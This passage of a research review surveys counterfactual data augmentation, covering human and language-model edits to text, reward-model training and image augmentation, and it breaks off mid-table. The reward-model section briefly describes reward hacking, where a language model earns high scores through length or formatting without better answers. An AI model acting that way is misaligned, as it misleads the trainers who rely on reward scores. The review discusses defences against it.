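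|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The largest gain was for sexism, where 79% of the edits changed a gender word. These edits were rather uniform, but they still produced a large gain because they changed an important feature. Editing gender words also seems to be a common habit. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) reports that both human editors and ChatGPT favour deleting them to make a sexist text harmless.

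### Edits that add spurious features

Editing can also strengthen a spurious feature. In the linear model, suppose an edit reversing *r* moves *s* one and a half times as far as the average difference between the labels. The weights, which were equal with ordinary data, become about 0.26 on *r* and 0.32 on *s*, so the model relies more on the spurious feature than on the robust one.

The extra negation words in the edited NLI data are a real example of this. Joshi and He found the same problem with shared words. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, the pair was more likely to be an entailment in the edited data than in ordinary SNLI.

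Asking editors for more kinds of change should help with both problems, because no single word would then appear in most of the edits that change a label. The researchers think the underlying difficulty is harder to remove, because an editor can change a sentence's meaning only by changing its words, and any word can become a clue to the label.

### Whether a stronger model needs the edits

Joshi and He expected edits to help less when a model has already learned from more general text. When they compared datasets of equal size, edits lowered accuracy on MNLI for RoBERTa but not for BERT.

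*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger comparison, also with training sets of equal size. On MNLI's matched examples, edited data raised BERT's accuracy from 57.4% to 58.5% and left RoBERTa's unchanged at 70.4%. It raised accuracy from 62.6% to 70.2% for T5, a later Google language model trained on more text than BERT. The amount of pretraining therefore does not reliably predict how much a model gains. RoBERTa did not benefit in either study, though the loss that Joshi and He found may not be typical.

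### Training methods for pairs

If a model learns too narrowly from edited pairs, changing how it trains may be cheaper than collecting better edits. Fan and colleagues add two penalties to the usual training objective. The first treats originals and edits as separate sources and favours features that predict the label equally well in both. The second penalises differences between the two texts in a pair, but only in the parts of the model's internal representation that do not affect its prediction.

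With human edits, the penalties raised RoBERTa's average OOD accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% on reviews and from 71.0% to 72.7% on NLI. With one set of automatically edited reviews, they raised it by 5.9 points. These gains are relative to training on the same edited data without the penalties, so they don't show whether editing was worthwhile. The paper's main unaugmented baseline is trained only on the seeds, so it uses fewer examples than the edited set contains.

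A separate comparison does match the dataset sizes, but two papers by the same researchers describe it differently. *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that plain edited data "cannot always outperform" the same amount of unaugmented data. The longer paper reports that edited data generally do better, except for one older kind of model on NLI. Both report steady gains from the penalties. The baseline, BERT trained on human-edited reviews, averaged 89.0% in one paper and 88.4% in the other, while the result with penalties was 90.1% in both. That 0.6-point difference is large next to gains of 1 or 2 points.

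Qiu and colleagues use contrastive training, which pulls the model's representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. They combine it with the usual loss:

total loss = *λ* · contrastive loss + (1 − *λ*) · classification loss

where *λ* sets the balance. They also put each original in the same training batch as its edits. The model must then separate a text from its edited copy, which differs in only a few words, and from unrelated texts with other labels, which differ in many ways. Separating the unrelated texts gives it a reason to use features that the editors left alone. Accuracy rose with batch size up to a point and then levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because the edited copies became too small a part of each batch.

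Their experiments give every method the same number of training examples. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over five NLI tests, all derived from MNLI.

| Training | BERT | RoBERTa | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 52.4 | 64.7 | 55.2 |
| No label-changing edits, contrastive training (better of two methods) | 52.4 | 65.9 | 62.5 |
| CAD | 52.7 | 63.8 | 63.7 |
| CAD with Fan and colleagues' penalties | 54.8 | 64.7 | 63.2 |
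| CAD with pairs and contrastive training | 55.6 | 66.8 | 65.0 |

Qiu and colleagues' method did best with all three models. But contrastive training also helps RoBERTa and T5 without edited data, so the second row is the fair control for the last. The method beats that control by about 3 points with BERT, 2.5 with T5 and 0.9 with RoBERTa. On reviews, its lead with RoBERTa is only 0.4 points. Better training therefore recovers some of the value of edits, but RoBERTa, the strongest of the three models on NLI, gets most of its gain over ordinary training without them.

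They also compared T5 trained on 20,000 original pairs with T5 trained on up to 8,300 originals and edits. As the number of edits per seed rose from one to four, average accuracy rose from 58.6% to 64.5%, compared with 61.2% for the 20,000 originals. The researchers credit the variety of the edits, but the edited set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 examples, which alone could have raised accuracy. Beating a set 2.4 times as large is some support for the strong form. However, most of the lead comes from one challenge set about shared words, where the model trained with edits scored 67.1% and the one trained only on originals scored 52.9%. On the other four tests, the lead was 1.5 points or less.

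### Choosing which examples to edit

Another remedy is to choose carefully which examples to edit. In active learning, a model trains in rounds and selects the examples for people to label next. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Active Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this to selecting examples to edit. They look for examples on which the model's predictions have varied most between rounds, on the theory that a small edit will change their labels. They group these by similarity and take one from each group for variety. During training, they mask the features that barely differ between an original and its edit.

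For each task, all methods received the same total number of examples, from about 200 for reviews to about 960 for Adversarial NLI. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on SNLI data and tested it on Adversarial NLI, their method reached 45.0% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for randomly chosen unedited examples and 38.9% for the best active-learning method without edits. When they kept the edits but chose the seeds with each of two standard selection rules, accuracy was 42.3% and 42.7%. Selection therefore accounts for about 2.5 points of the gain, and the edits and masking account for much of the rest.

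The choice of which examples to edit mattered more for models trained on Adversarial NLI and tested on SNLI. Editing the 300 examples with the most variable predictions gave 50.6% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for the 300 with the least variable predictions. On the in-domain test, editing the least variable examples gave slightly higher accuracy.

Deng and colleagues also tested whether any kind of human effort would have helped, by having people write additional examples with the same label as the selected ones. This raised OOD accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowered in-domain accuracy by 7.5. Changing the label therefore seems to matter here, although these training sets all have fewer than 2,000 examples, the size at which Joshi and He found that the advantage of edits ended. The unedited sets were also no quicker to produce, since annotators took an average of 48 seconds to edit a tweet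 and 54 to label one.

### Measuring variety directly

Counting kinds of edit is a crude measure of variety, and so is counting distinct word sequences. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, instead measure how differently the examples would change a model. For each example they compute the gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the weights of a small language model. They scale every gradient to the same length, and their score, G-Vendi, is

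exp(−Σ *λᵢ* log *λᵢ*)

where the *λᵢ* are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between gradients, divided by the number of examples. The score is roughly the number of distinct directions in the data. A hundred copies of one example score 1, and a hundred examples with entirely unrelated gradients score 100.

To test the measure, they had a language model generate 1.5 million examples each for NLI and mathematics. They then trained over 300 models on subsets that differed in variety, comparing subsets of equal size. For NLI, the rank correlation between variety and average performance on seven OOD tests was 0.89 for G-Vendi, 0.84 for a measure based on the texts' meaning and 0.66 for one based on two-word sequences. The weaker correlation for word sequences may be one reason Huang and colleagues' counts only partly explained their results.

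High-variety sets of 10,000 examples often led to better out-of-distribution performance than low-variety sets of 100,000. Size mattered more for in-domain tests.

The kind of variety also mattered. Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 seed problems and 100 descriptions of imaginary people, and another from 100 seeds and 10,000 descriptions. On OOD tests, measured relative to a model trained on the full pool, models trained on 10,000 problems from the first set scored 54.8, while those trained on 50,000 from the second scored 42.1. The second set had more varied topics and wording, but its problems required fewer kinds of reasoning. The problems were new rather than minimal edits, so the experiment does not measure the value of CAD, but it suggests that adding seeds helps more than making many edits of a few.

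*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) also found, in a synthetic prediction task, that more varied pretraining data reduced error both in-domain and OOD. In medical imaging, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) compares edited copies of labelled images with images that a model generates freely. When few images had labels, the edited copies were less varied and the generated images made better training data. Joshi and He found edits most useful in small datasets, but those datasets still had hundreds of seeds. They also compared edits with ordinary examples, not with the output of a generator that could go beyond the seeds.

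## Edits written by language models

A language model can write edits much faster than people can. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used one to edit a collection of film-review sentences in 75 minutes on 32 graphics processors. But machine-written edits have two problems that matter less with human editors. Many don't change the label as intended. The model that writes them was also trained on far more text than the training set contains, so a gain may come from its knowledge rather than from the edits.

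### From seed to training example

Each edit starts from a labelled example, called a seed. Most studies use the whole training set as seeds, but some seeds don't produce an edit. In one version of their method, Howard and colleagues kept the neutral opening of each sentence and replaced the rest. They couldn't edit "Long, boring, blasphemous" because it opens with its opinion. Only 4,732 of their 8,173 sentences produced an edit, so blunt opinions are probably rarer among the edits.

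The next step is choosing what to change. Treviso, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *CREST*, trained a classifier to pick out up to 30% of a review's words and judge the review from those alone, then blanked out those words. Bae and colleagues found which parts of speech affect accuracy most and prompted a language model to change those words. Howard and colleagues instead picked out phrases to keep, such as "plot devices", that carry the topic but no opinion.

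A language model then writes the new text. Treviso and colleagues put the opposite label in front of the blanked-out review and had a small version of T5 fill the gaps. Howard and colleagues used two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that other researchers had trained further, one on favourable film sentences and the other on unfavourable ones. To reverse a favourable sentence, Howard and colleagues had the copy trained on unfavourable sentences write a new one containing the original's topic phrases.

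The next step is to check whether each edit reversed the label. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "This movie is full of grace", which is favourable. If the generator replaces "grace" with "mistakes", the sentence becomes unfavourable, so it passes the check and enters the training set with the opposite label. Replacing "grace" with "finesse" leaves the sentence favourable, so that edit fails. Without the check, the classifier would be trained to treat "finesse" as unfavourable.

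Real failures can be harder to spot. In an example from Howard and colleagues, an older program that swaps words for their antonyms edited a favourable comment about a video game. It changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", but the comment remained favourable because the writer still couldn't wait to buy the game.

Filtering removes unusable edits. In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) generated questions about passages of text and dropped those that the passage didn't seem to answer, unless at least two of three question-answering models gave the same answer as the generator. Training usually treats the remaining edits like any other examples.

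### When the label is wrong

Howard and colleagues read 50 edits from each of four automatic methods. Their own two methods reversed the verdict in 46% and 40% of cases, and two older ones in 28% and 24%. They counted ungrammatical text as a failure, so the share with wrong labels is somewhat lower than these figures imply. Treviso and colleagues ran an independent classifier on their edited film reviews. It assigned the intended label to 76% of them, compared with 93% of human edits. They also had two people rate 50 reviews from a version that replaced up to half the words. These edits averaged 4.1 out of 5 for matching the intended label, compared with 4.6 for human edits.

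It may seem surprising that such data could help at all. The linear model with one robust feature *r* and one spurious feature *s* offers an explanation. Suppose that a share *p* of the edited copies fail at random, so that the text stays the same but still gets the opposite label. The equations for the weights become

2*a* + *pb* = 1 − *p*

*pa* + 2*b* = 0

and therefore *b* = −*pa*/2. If half the edits fail, the weights are about 0.27 on *r* and −0.07 on *s*.

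| Training data | Same source | *s* unrelated to the label | *s* reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Edited, no failures | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Edited, half fail | 77% | 83% | 89% |

A failed copy repeats its seed's text under the opposite label, so the two cancel out. This shrinks the weight on *r* but gives no support to the spurious feature. With unlimited data, performance on a new source drops by only a point. The drop would be larger with a small training set, because chance patterns can more easily outweigh smaller weights. The result also requires the failures to be random. If the generator failed mostly on sarcastic reviews, the classifier would learn the wrong relationship between sarcasm and the label.

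Balashankar and colleagues tested how much the labels matter. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 4,000 film-review sentences from SST-2 and then on 1,000 edits from Polyjuice, a program that makes eight kinds of change. People had labelled 100 of the edits. A second classifier, trained on those 100, labelled the other 900 based on the original sentence, its label and the edit. The table shows error rates in percent.

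| How the other 900 edits got their labels | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Same label as the seed, except for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 | 15.4 |
| Original classifier's prediction | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
| Second classifier | 8.0 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 14.2 |
| Second classifier, also given the original's predictions | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
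| As above, with edits chosen for uncertainty | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

The second and third rows are controls. They add as many edits as the later rows but give no benefit, so extra text and training can't explain the improvement. Labels from the original classifier don't help because it already makes those predictions. The setup in the last row cuts errors by 22% to 36% across the paper's six tests, more than the 14% to 21% given in its abstract.

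On a separate test of edited sentences, the method did about as well as using human labels for all 1,000 edits. It relied on more human work than 100 labels, though, because Polyjuice was trained on edits that people wrote.

### Adding more edits

Treviso and colleagues varied the number of edits. They started from 22,500 IMDb reviews and discarded any edit whose intended label differed from their own classifier's prediction. The table gives percent accuracy, averaged over five runs.

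| Edits added, relative to IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| 8%, human | 76.6 | 80.7 | 86.3 | 89.1 |
| 1%, machine | 77.2 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 88.8 |
| 4%, machine | 77.7 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 89.8 |
| 8%, machine | 76.6 | 80.2 | 86.1 | 88.2 |
| 85%, machine | 76.8 | 79.3 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| 100%, machine, unfiltered | 76.7 | 80.6 | 86.4 | 89.1 |

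Adding about 900 machine edits (4%) to a set of 22,500 reviews raised accuracy by 1.0 to 1.3 points on all four tests, a larger gain than 1,700 human edits produced. With about 19,000 machine edits (85%), accuracy fell below the baseline on three of the tests. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and 4% was the best of several amounts tried, so the evidence for an ideal amount is weak. The results don't include a comparison with 900 added ordinary reviews, although so few would probably have made little difference. Results on NLI were mixed. The full unfiltered set of machine edits raised accuracy from 73.7% to 74.7% on a harder part of SNLI and from 69.5% to 71.2% on a challenge set about word meanings, but on MNLI's matched examples accuracy was 64.6% without the edits and 64.5% with them.

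The last two rows suggest that quantity may not have caused the decline. The unfiltered set is larger and, by the independent classifier's count, has more wrong labels, yet it did better on three of the four tests. This is possibly because the filter relied on a classifier trained on the original reviews. If that classifier associates "horror" with unfavourable verdicts, it will tend to reject favourable horror reviews, which are the kind of edit that would have corrected that association.

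Howard and colleagues ran a size-matched comparison. Every training set below has 8,173 sentences, and all but the first include 2,203 edits.

| Training data | Tweets | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| With antonym swaps | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| With Howard and colleagues' edits, neutral opening kept | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| With human edits | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

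Each figure is an average of 30 runs, so the 1.5-point gain on Amazon is well beyond chance, but there is essentially no gain on Yelp. These results modestly support the weak form of the claim, with machine edits matching human ones on Amazon but not on tweets. When Howard and colleagues raised the number of edits from 4,732 to 7,489, accuracy kept rising on expert-edited film reviews but levelled off on Amazon.

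The gains in question answering are larger but harder to interpret. Sachdeva and colleagues added about 50,000 to 70,000 generated questions to SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are phrases in a passage. RoBERTa's average score on six other datasets rose by 1.9 to 4.2 points, depending on the generator, but changed little on SQuAD itself. These are edits only in a loose sense, because for each seed example the method retrieves a different passage and has a language model write a new question and answer about it. In the main comparison, the baseline had no additional questions or passages, so the new material and the larger training set could account for much of the gain.

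### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent systems do more to get the label right. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edits repeatedly in response to feedback, which nearly doubled the rate of successful label changes compared with prompting it once. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, the system's validated edits raised accuracy on edited test pairs twice as much as edits from a simple prompt, which raised it by 5.9 points.

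Poor edits can also lower accuracy. *Macro* (2026) reports that edits from a weaker method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2% on two multilingual topic-classification datasets, while edits from its own method raised it on both. The test sets came from the same source as the training data, so these results don't measure OOD accuracy.

In *Macro* and *iFlip*, as in *Truth or Twist?*, the augmented model has more training data than the baseline, which could explain part of any gain. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, adding edits in several languages worked better than adding only English ones, especially for Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, but it also gave the model more text in those languages, which could explain some of the difference.

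*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests paraphrased instructions in robotics against a closely matched control. The control has the same training recipe, number of steps and data as the augmented model, but is trained on only the original wording of each instruction. Augmentation raised success by 27.2 points on wordings that neither model had trained on. The paraphrases keep the meaning of the instruction, so this result supports augmentation by paraphrase more than edits that reverse a label.

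### What the generator already knows

Comparing edits with the same number of ordinary examples can't rule out that a gain comes from the knowledge of the language model that wrote them, because only the edits contain any of that knowledge.

To see what needs separating, let *B* be the OOD accuracy after training on the originals alone, *E* the accuracy after adding a number of edits, and *F* the accuracy after adding the same number of fresh examples from the same generator. Then

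*E* − *B* = (*F* − *B*) + (*E* − *F*)

Most studies report the left-hand side. *F* − *B* is what the generator contributes by supplying more examples of any kind. *E* − *F* is what it contributes by editing, so there was no reason to edit if *E* and *F* are equal.

Howard and colleagues came close to measuring *E* − *F*. They had the same two copies of GPT-2 write sentences from only the first word of each seed, with no topic phrases to include. On every test except IMDb's own, training on these sentences gave substantially worse results than training on the edits. This is good evidence that staying close to the seed helped. However, the fresh sentences had a lower proportion of distinct two-word sequences (0.32 compared with 0.45), so some of the gap may reflect a lack of variety that better prompting could have fixed.

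Another control is to have the generator label existing text without changing it. If a classifier trained on, say, a few thousand Amazon reviews labelled this way did as well as one trained on edits, the generator's judgement would be enough to explain the gain. The main comparisons by Howard, Treviso, Sachdeva, Balashankar and their colleagues don't include this control. Balashankar and colleagues' third row looks similar, but the original classifier labels the edits there, so the labels add no outside knowledge.

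The generator can also do the task itself. If it classifies the OOD test much more accurately than the augmented classifier, the edits may simply pass its ability on to a smaller model. If it does worse than the classifier did before augmentation, that explanation is less plausible. *Macro* reports part of this comparison by testing a model before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the originals raised that score by 5.4% on one dataset and 56.9% on the other, so the model's prior knowledge was far from sufficient on the second. The four studies from 2022 and 2023 don't report their generators' own accuracy on the OOD tests alongside their main results.

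Howard and colleagues' results contain signs that the edits carried information from GPT-2's own training. Their copies of GPT-2 had received additional training on all of SST-2, including its test sentences. In their full comparison, where set sizes differ, adding the GPT-2 edits raised the classifier's accuracy on SST-2 from 90.3% to over 92%, while adding human edits lowered it to 89.7%. On tweets, which were not part of that additional training, human edits did much better than GPT-2 edits. Howard and colleagues think SST-2 sentences are unlikely to have entered the classifier's training data directly, since the seeds came from IMDb, but GPT-2's edits could have reproduced the style of SST-2 without copying a sentence. Adding SST-2's training sentences to the baseline's training data would be a simple source-matched control.

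In experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, the generator with the largest average gain, GPT-NeoxT, also did best on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where the score rose from 47.9 to 53.2. They think this is probably because its training data included medical papers from PubMed Central. An older method in their comparison used a question generator trained on Natural Questions, which is also one of the six OOD tests. A dataset can thus be out-of-distribution for the classifier but not for the generator. Generated images have a similar problem, so studies of them need a control that retrieves real pictures from the generator's training data.

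### Edited answers for reward models

Researchers now use the same methods to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. If the better answers also tend to be longer or more neatly formatted, it may learn to reward length or formatting. The language model can then earn high scores without giving better answers, which is known as reward hacking.

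Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called Crome in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. They ask Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, which attributes, such as factual accuracy, make an answer to a given question good. Gemini then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse, and the two versions form a training example. As with human edits, the method doesn't require anyone to list the spurious features.

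Rewriting can still change spurious features, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Srivastava and colleagues therefore take pairs of answers, attach an unrelated question and label each pair a tie. Neither answer is useful for the new question, so differences in length and polish should not affect the score. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−Δ)), the loss is −log σ(Δ) when the first answer is better, and for a tie it is

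−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when the scores are equal. Finally, they keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. This selects for difficulty as well as for the edit, much as Khashabi and colleagues' procedure did with yes/no questions.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of reward models based on Gemma-2-9B that compare two answers directly. The models are trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs, and tested on RewardBench, which is OOD because it comes from other sources. RRM is an earlier method that also augments the data, by re-pairing existing questions and answers. In the last row, the smaller open model Gemma-3-27B replaces Gemini as the generator.

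| Training | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback only | 81.2 | 97.9 | 63.6 | 77.5 | 85.9 |
| RRM | 82.5 | 97.1 | 71.1 | 74.7 | 87.3 |
| Crome, edits by Gemini | 87.8 | 97.5 | 72.3 | 87.1 | 94.4 |
| Crome, edits by Gemma-3-27B | 85.2 | 97.2 | 68.8 | 83.5 | 91.1 |

With Gemini's edits, Crome had the highest average in all six combinations of base model and reward-model design. The gains were mostly in safety and reasoning. Crome scored below RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations and on hard chat in three.

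A second test, reWordBench, alters RewardBench's inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better than the baselines on 21 of 23 alterations. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% on the altered inputs, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so most of its lead over RRM was already present on the unaltered inputs.

Srivastava and colleagues also had each reward model choose the best of several answers written by Gemma-2-9B, and GPT-4 compared the choices. When the reward models had 32 answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the plain reward model's 22% of the time, and the rest were ties.

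Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome using only rewritten answers, without the pairs labelled as ties. It did worse on both RewardBench and reWordBench than every version that included ties. Making a tie by attaching an unrelated question to existing answers requires no new writing about the topic, so part of Crome's benefit may not depend on what Gemini knows. The ties also compensate for a weakness in the theory. Srivastava and colleagues prove that the number of spurious features has only a logarithmic effect on the error, but they assume that changing a causal attribute leaves the spurious ones alone, which is false when making an answer clearer also makes it longer.

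The last row of the table is a partial test of the knowledge confound. Crome still beats the baselines with a weaker generator, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest that its strength therefore goes beyond the generator's knowledge. But its average lead over RRM falls from 5.3 points to 2.6. The baselines differ little between the two experiments, so about half the lead seems to depend on which model writes the edits. Even the weaker generator, Gemma-3-27B, is three times the size of the model it helps to train. A more direct way to separate Gemini's knowledge from the effect of the edits would be to have Gemini write the same number of new answer pairs from scratch, or choose the better answer in UltraFeedback's existing pairs.

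## Augmented images compared with additional images

A simple program can alter a photograph without changing its label. For example, a mirror image of a cat still shows a cat. Reversing the verdict of a review, by contrast, takes a person or a language model. Because altering images this way takes almost no effort, researchers can compare augmentation with ordinary data over a much wider range of dataset sizes than they have for text.

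Common alterations include cropping, flipping, blurring and changing the colours. Programs usually apply them at random, and differently each time an image is used in training. TrivialAug, for example, picks from a list of 14 alterations, while AugMix alters several copies of an image and blends them. Mixup blends two different images and also their labels.

Besides adding examples, augmentation may help in three ways. A model that sees pictures in both orientations can learn to give the same answer for both, a property called invariance. Altered pictures can also differ from anything in the original collection, and so prepare the model for unfamiliar images. Finally, random alterations add noise to training, which can regularize the model, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of its training examples less closely.

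### An exchange rate for augmentation

In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) calculate how many additional real images would raise accuracy as much as augmentation does. They trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on subsets of CINIC-10, a collection of about 200,000 small pictures in ten classes. Every run in the main experiments had 60,000 training steps regardless of dataset size, so longer training can't explain the gains, though it could in some of the text experiments.

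Without augmentation, accuracy closely followed a power law, which can be written as

accuracy = *b* − *k* · *n*^(−*c*)

where *n* is the number of images, *b* is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, and *k* and *c* are positive constants. If *c* is 1/2, for example, halving the distance to the ceiling takes four times as many images.

Now suppose that training on *x* augmented images gives accuracy *A*. The number of ordinary images needed for the same accuracy is

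*n* = (*k* / (*b* − *A*))^(1/*c*)

so augmentation is worth *n* − *x* additional images. Dividing *n* by *x* gives the exchange rate as a ratio. If *A* is at or above *b*, there is no exchange rate, because the curve never reaches that accuracy.

For random horizontal flips of 48,000 images, the ratio is 1.88. The classifier trained with flips was as accurate as one trained on 1.88 × 48,000 = 90,240 ordinary images, so flipping helped as much as adding 42,240 images. Flipping can produce only one new version of each image, so each mirror image was worth about 0.88 of a new image.

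Other flips are less useful. Training only on upside-down pictures worked about as well as training on 2,400 ordinary ones. For handwritten letters, training on 48,000 examples with random horizontal flips worked only as well as training on about 7,700 without flips, probably because a mirrored "b" looks like a "d".

### How the rate changes with dataset size

The best augmentation depends on how many images the training set already has. With 50,000 images, TrivialAug combined with flips and crops helped about as much as adding 100,000 images, but its value fell quickly as the dataset grew. Horizontal flips helped less at first, but they keep helping up to about 350,000 images if the fitted curves hold beyond the available data.

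Geiping and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between variety and consistency with the original data. They tested it by replacing each of 48,000 images with a fixed number of TrivialAug copies, this time without flips and crops. With one copy per image, the copies were as useful for training as about 35,000 originals. With eight per image they were as useful as 72,000, and with 32, about 90,000. Each copy is a poorer example than its original, but the copies differ enough that many together are more useful.

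These rates are rough. At a starting size of 48,000 images, interpolating between measured accuracies instead of using the fitted curve raised the estimated value of TrivialAug with flips and crops from 100,000 to about 144,000 additional images. Rates also depend on the number of training steps and are higher for wider networks.

### Exchange rates on unfamiliar images

The researchers tested the same classifiers on two other collections. CIFAR-10 has the same ten classes, but its makers processed the images slightly differently. CIFAR-10-C consists of CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise, blur and artificial fog. The table shows exchange rates for 48,000 CINIC-10 images with random augmentation.

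| Augmentation | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 1.66 | 0.63 |
| Crops | 2.59 | 1.91 | 0.67 |
| Flips and crops | 3.79 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Colour changes | 0.93 | 1.08 | 163 |
| Blur | 0.76 | 1.40 | No rate |
| TrivialAug | 2.12 | 4.78 | No rate |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops | 4.00 | 7.60 | No rate |

The largest unaugmented set had 192,000 images, four times the starting size, so rates above 4 are extrapolations. The rate of 163 indicates little more than that the true rate is large. "No rate" means that the classifier did better than the fitted curve predicts for any number of ordinary images.

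In these results, an augmentation's effect on in-domain accuracy is a poor guide to its effect on OOD accuracy. Training on 48,000 images with blurring gives about the same CINIC-10 accuracy as training on 36,000 ordinary images, but it gives higher CIFAR-10-C accuracy than any number of ordinary images. Flips and crops raise CINIC-10 accuracy as much as adding almost three times the original number of images, but they lower accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

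Comparisons between augmented and additional images provide some of the clearest support for the strong form of the claim. In a direct measurement on CIFAR-10-C, models trained on 48,000 images augmented with TrivialAug did better than models trained on 192,000 ordinary images. According to the fitted curves, about 3,000 images augmented with TrivialAug, flips and crops would do as well as any number of ordinary ones.

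The weak form also holds when each of the 48,000 images is replaced with a single TrivialAug copy, which keeps the number of images and training steps the same. On CIFAR-10-C, this augmented set also did better than any number of originals, although it was worth only 0.72 times as much as the originals on CINIC-10 and 0.89 times as much on CIFAR-10.

### Separating the three contributions

Augmentation adds something besides invariance, mainly when data are scarce. Geiping and colleagues compared ordinary networks trained with random horizontal flips to three designs with flip invariance built in. One averaged the predictions for a picture and its mirror image, another turned every picture to a standard orientation, and the third restricted the network's filters so that flips could not affect the answer. The ordinary networks did better on small and medium datasets, but the invariant networks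 caught up as the data grew.

To test the effect of variety, the researchers took one picture from each of ten classes and rotated it by many different angles. The classifier had to identify which of the ten pictures each image showed. They then augmented the training data with flips and crops, which produce images that no rotation could. Crops raised accuracy greatly, even though the test contained no cropped pictures. They helped especially when the test used rotated versions of other pictures from the same classes.

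The evidence on randomness is less direct. During training, the researchers measured how much the gradient varied from one batch to the next. After training, they measured how far they could move the network's weights in a random direction before its errors became large. If the weights can move further, the solution is "flatter", which researchers associate with better accuracy on new data.

| Augmentation of CIFAR-10 | Gradient variation | Flatness |
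|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Flips and crops, four fixed copies | 13.6 | 10.1 |
| Flips and crops, new copies each time | 24.7 | 16.3 |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops, four fixed copies | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| TrivialAug, flips and crops, new copies each time | 31.3 | 20.1 |

New random copies increased both measures, as expected. But when the researchers repeated the test with another network on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, random flips and crops changed neither measure noticeably. The measurements also don't show how much accuracy the randomness adds. On CINIC-10, the exchange rate was 1.87 for thirty-two fixed TrivialAug copies of each image and 2.12 for new copies each time, and part of that small gap must come from the greater variety of the new copies.

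Variety is the best explanation for the gains on CIFAR-10-C. Flips provide invariance and randomness too, but they lowered accuracy there.

### When the augmentation resembles the test

Blurred training images may help on CIFAR-10-C simply because some of its test images are blurred. Researchers usually remove the test's own corruptions from their augmentation, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, show that other augmentations can still resemble those corruptions. For instance, overlaying shifted copies of a picture makes it look blurred. In their experiment, classifiers trained on overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion blur than those trained on unaltered pictures, while colour changes didn't help.

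To measure resemblance, they feed a picture into a trained network before and after an alteration and record the change in the network's last internal layer. Averaging this change over 100 pictures gives a vector *f*(*t*) for each alteration *t*. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

min over *a* of ‖*f*(*a*) − average of *f*(*c*)‖

where *a* runs over 100,000 random alterations from the method, and the average is over 100 random versions *c* of the corruption. They call this the minimal sample distance.

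The formula uses the closest alteration, not the average one, because a model can learn from rare examples. When the researchers trained a classifier on a mixture of two corruptions, its error on one stayed low until that corruption almost disappeared from the mixture. Small additions to MNLI also had a large effect on performance on the HANS challenge set.

They then trained classifiers with all 512 combinations of nine basic alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to the corruption generally gave lower error. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies widely between ordinary pictures.

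If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that the augmentation doesn't resemble. The researchers created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of the ImageNet photo collection. They adjusted the severity so that a classifier trained with only standard augmentation had about the same error on both sets. The table shows percent error, and its last two columns show the reduction from the standard classifier's error.

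| Method | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Reduction, ImageNet-C | Reduction, dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
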